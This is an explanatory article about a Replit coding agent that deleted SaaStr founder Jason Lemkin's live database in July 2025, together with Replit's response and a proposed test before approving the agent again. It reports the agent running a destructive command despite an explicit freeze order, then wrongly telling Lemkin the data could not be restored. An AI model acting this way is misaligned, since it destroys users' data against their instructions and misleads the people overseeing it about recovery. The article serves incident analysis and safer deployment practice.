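In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and described the episode publicly as it happened. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent ran a destructive command although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission.

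The agent had access to the live database while it was still developing the application, and the order to freeze changes existed only as text that nothing in the software enforced. The agent also disobeyed an instruction, but that finding is less useful because it would lead to a more strongly worded instruction, and Lemkin had already repeated his.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have lost the records for good. An agent that caused a failure is a poor source of advice on recovering from it, so staff need recovery instructions that do not depend on the agent, and they need to practice them before a failure occurs.

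Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring backups easier, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code. Separating the databases deals with the cause most directly, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and the user is not watching.

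Masad apologized, gave an explanation and made a promise in his announcement, but he did not show that the changes worked. A company deciding whether to approve the agent again would have to test them itself. It could give the new version a copy of the database, order a freeze, and assign tasks that might lead the agent to make changes anyway. The company should also try to reach the live database from the agent's account, which tests the new barrier however the agent behaves. If the agent makes no changes during the freeze and the barrier blocks access, the agent should return to supervised use under a new approval that names the version, the databases it may change and the person who accepts the remaining risk.
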